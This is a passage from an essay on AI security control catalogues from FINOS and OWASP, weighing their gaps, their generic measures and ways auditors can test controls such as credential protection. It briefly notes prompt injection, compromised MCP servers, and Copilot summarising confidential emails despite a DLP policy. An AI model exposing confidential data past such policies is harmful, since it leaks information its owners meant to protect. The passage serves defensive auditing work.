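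Catalogues can also draw attention to risks that a company hasn't yet met. A team worried about prompt injection might not have thought about skills or compromised MCP servers, and FINOS has entries for both. But it has no entry on misjudged data sensitivity, so even a long list can have gaps. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* describes top-ten lists as tools for awareness and OWASP's own list for language models as intentionally incomplete.

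Critics object that catalogue entries are too generic to guide anyone. FINOS's credential control lists 60 measures, from restricting environment variables to storage with no network connection, without ranking them by priority. FINOS's *AI Firewall Implementation and Management*, the sister catalogue's version of the firewall control, lists eight related threats. Two concern prompt injection, but another is an outage at the model provider, which inspecting prompts can't prevent. FINOS suggests using its risk identification method to select the entries relevant to each use. This partly answers the objection, but a small team still has to decide which of the 60 measures to adopt first.

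The argument for auditing is stronger when a requirement describes something an auditor can observe. For example, the sister catalogue's version of the *Agentic System Credential Protection Framework* forbids exposing credentials to an agent's memory, prompts, logs or working files. An auditor can check this by planting a fake credential, having the agent do an ordinary task, and searching the transcript for the credential.

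Other requirements encourage box-ticking. FINOS requires companies to manage their AI firewall's rules centrally and keep a record of versions, but a company could do both with rules that stop no attacks. Microsoft's customers could have passed an audit that only checked for a DLP policy while Copilot was summarising confidential emails. In OWASP's overview, Dimitri van Zantvliet, the cybersecurity director of Dutch Railways, praises an approach based on actual risk because it spares engineers "irrelevant checklists".

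Auditors can reduce box-ticking by asking for the result of a recent test instead of a policy document. FINOS requires companies to follow a documented response process when monitoring detects leaked data. An auditor can test that process by reporting a planted credential as leaked and measuring how long the owner takes to revoke it.
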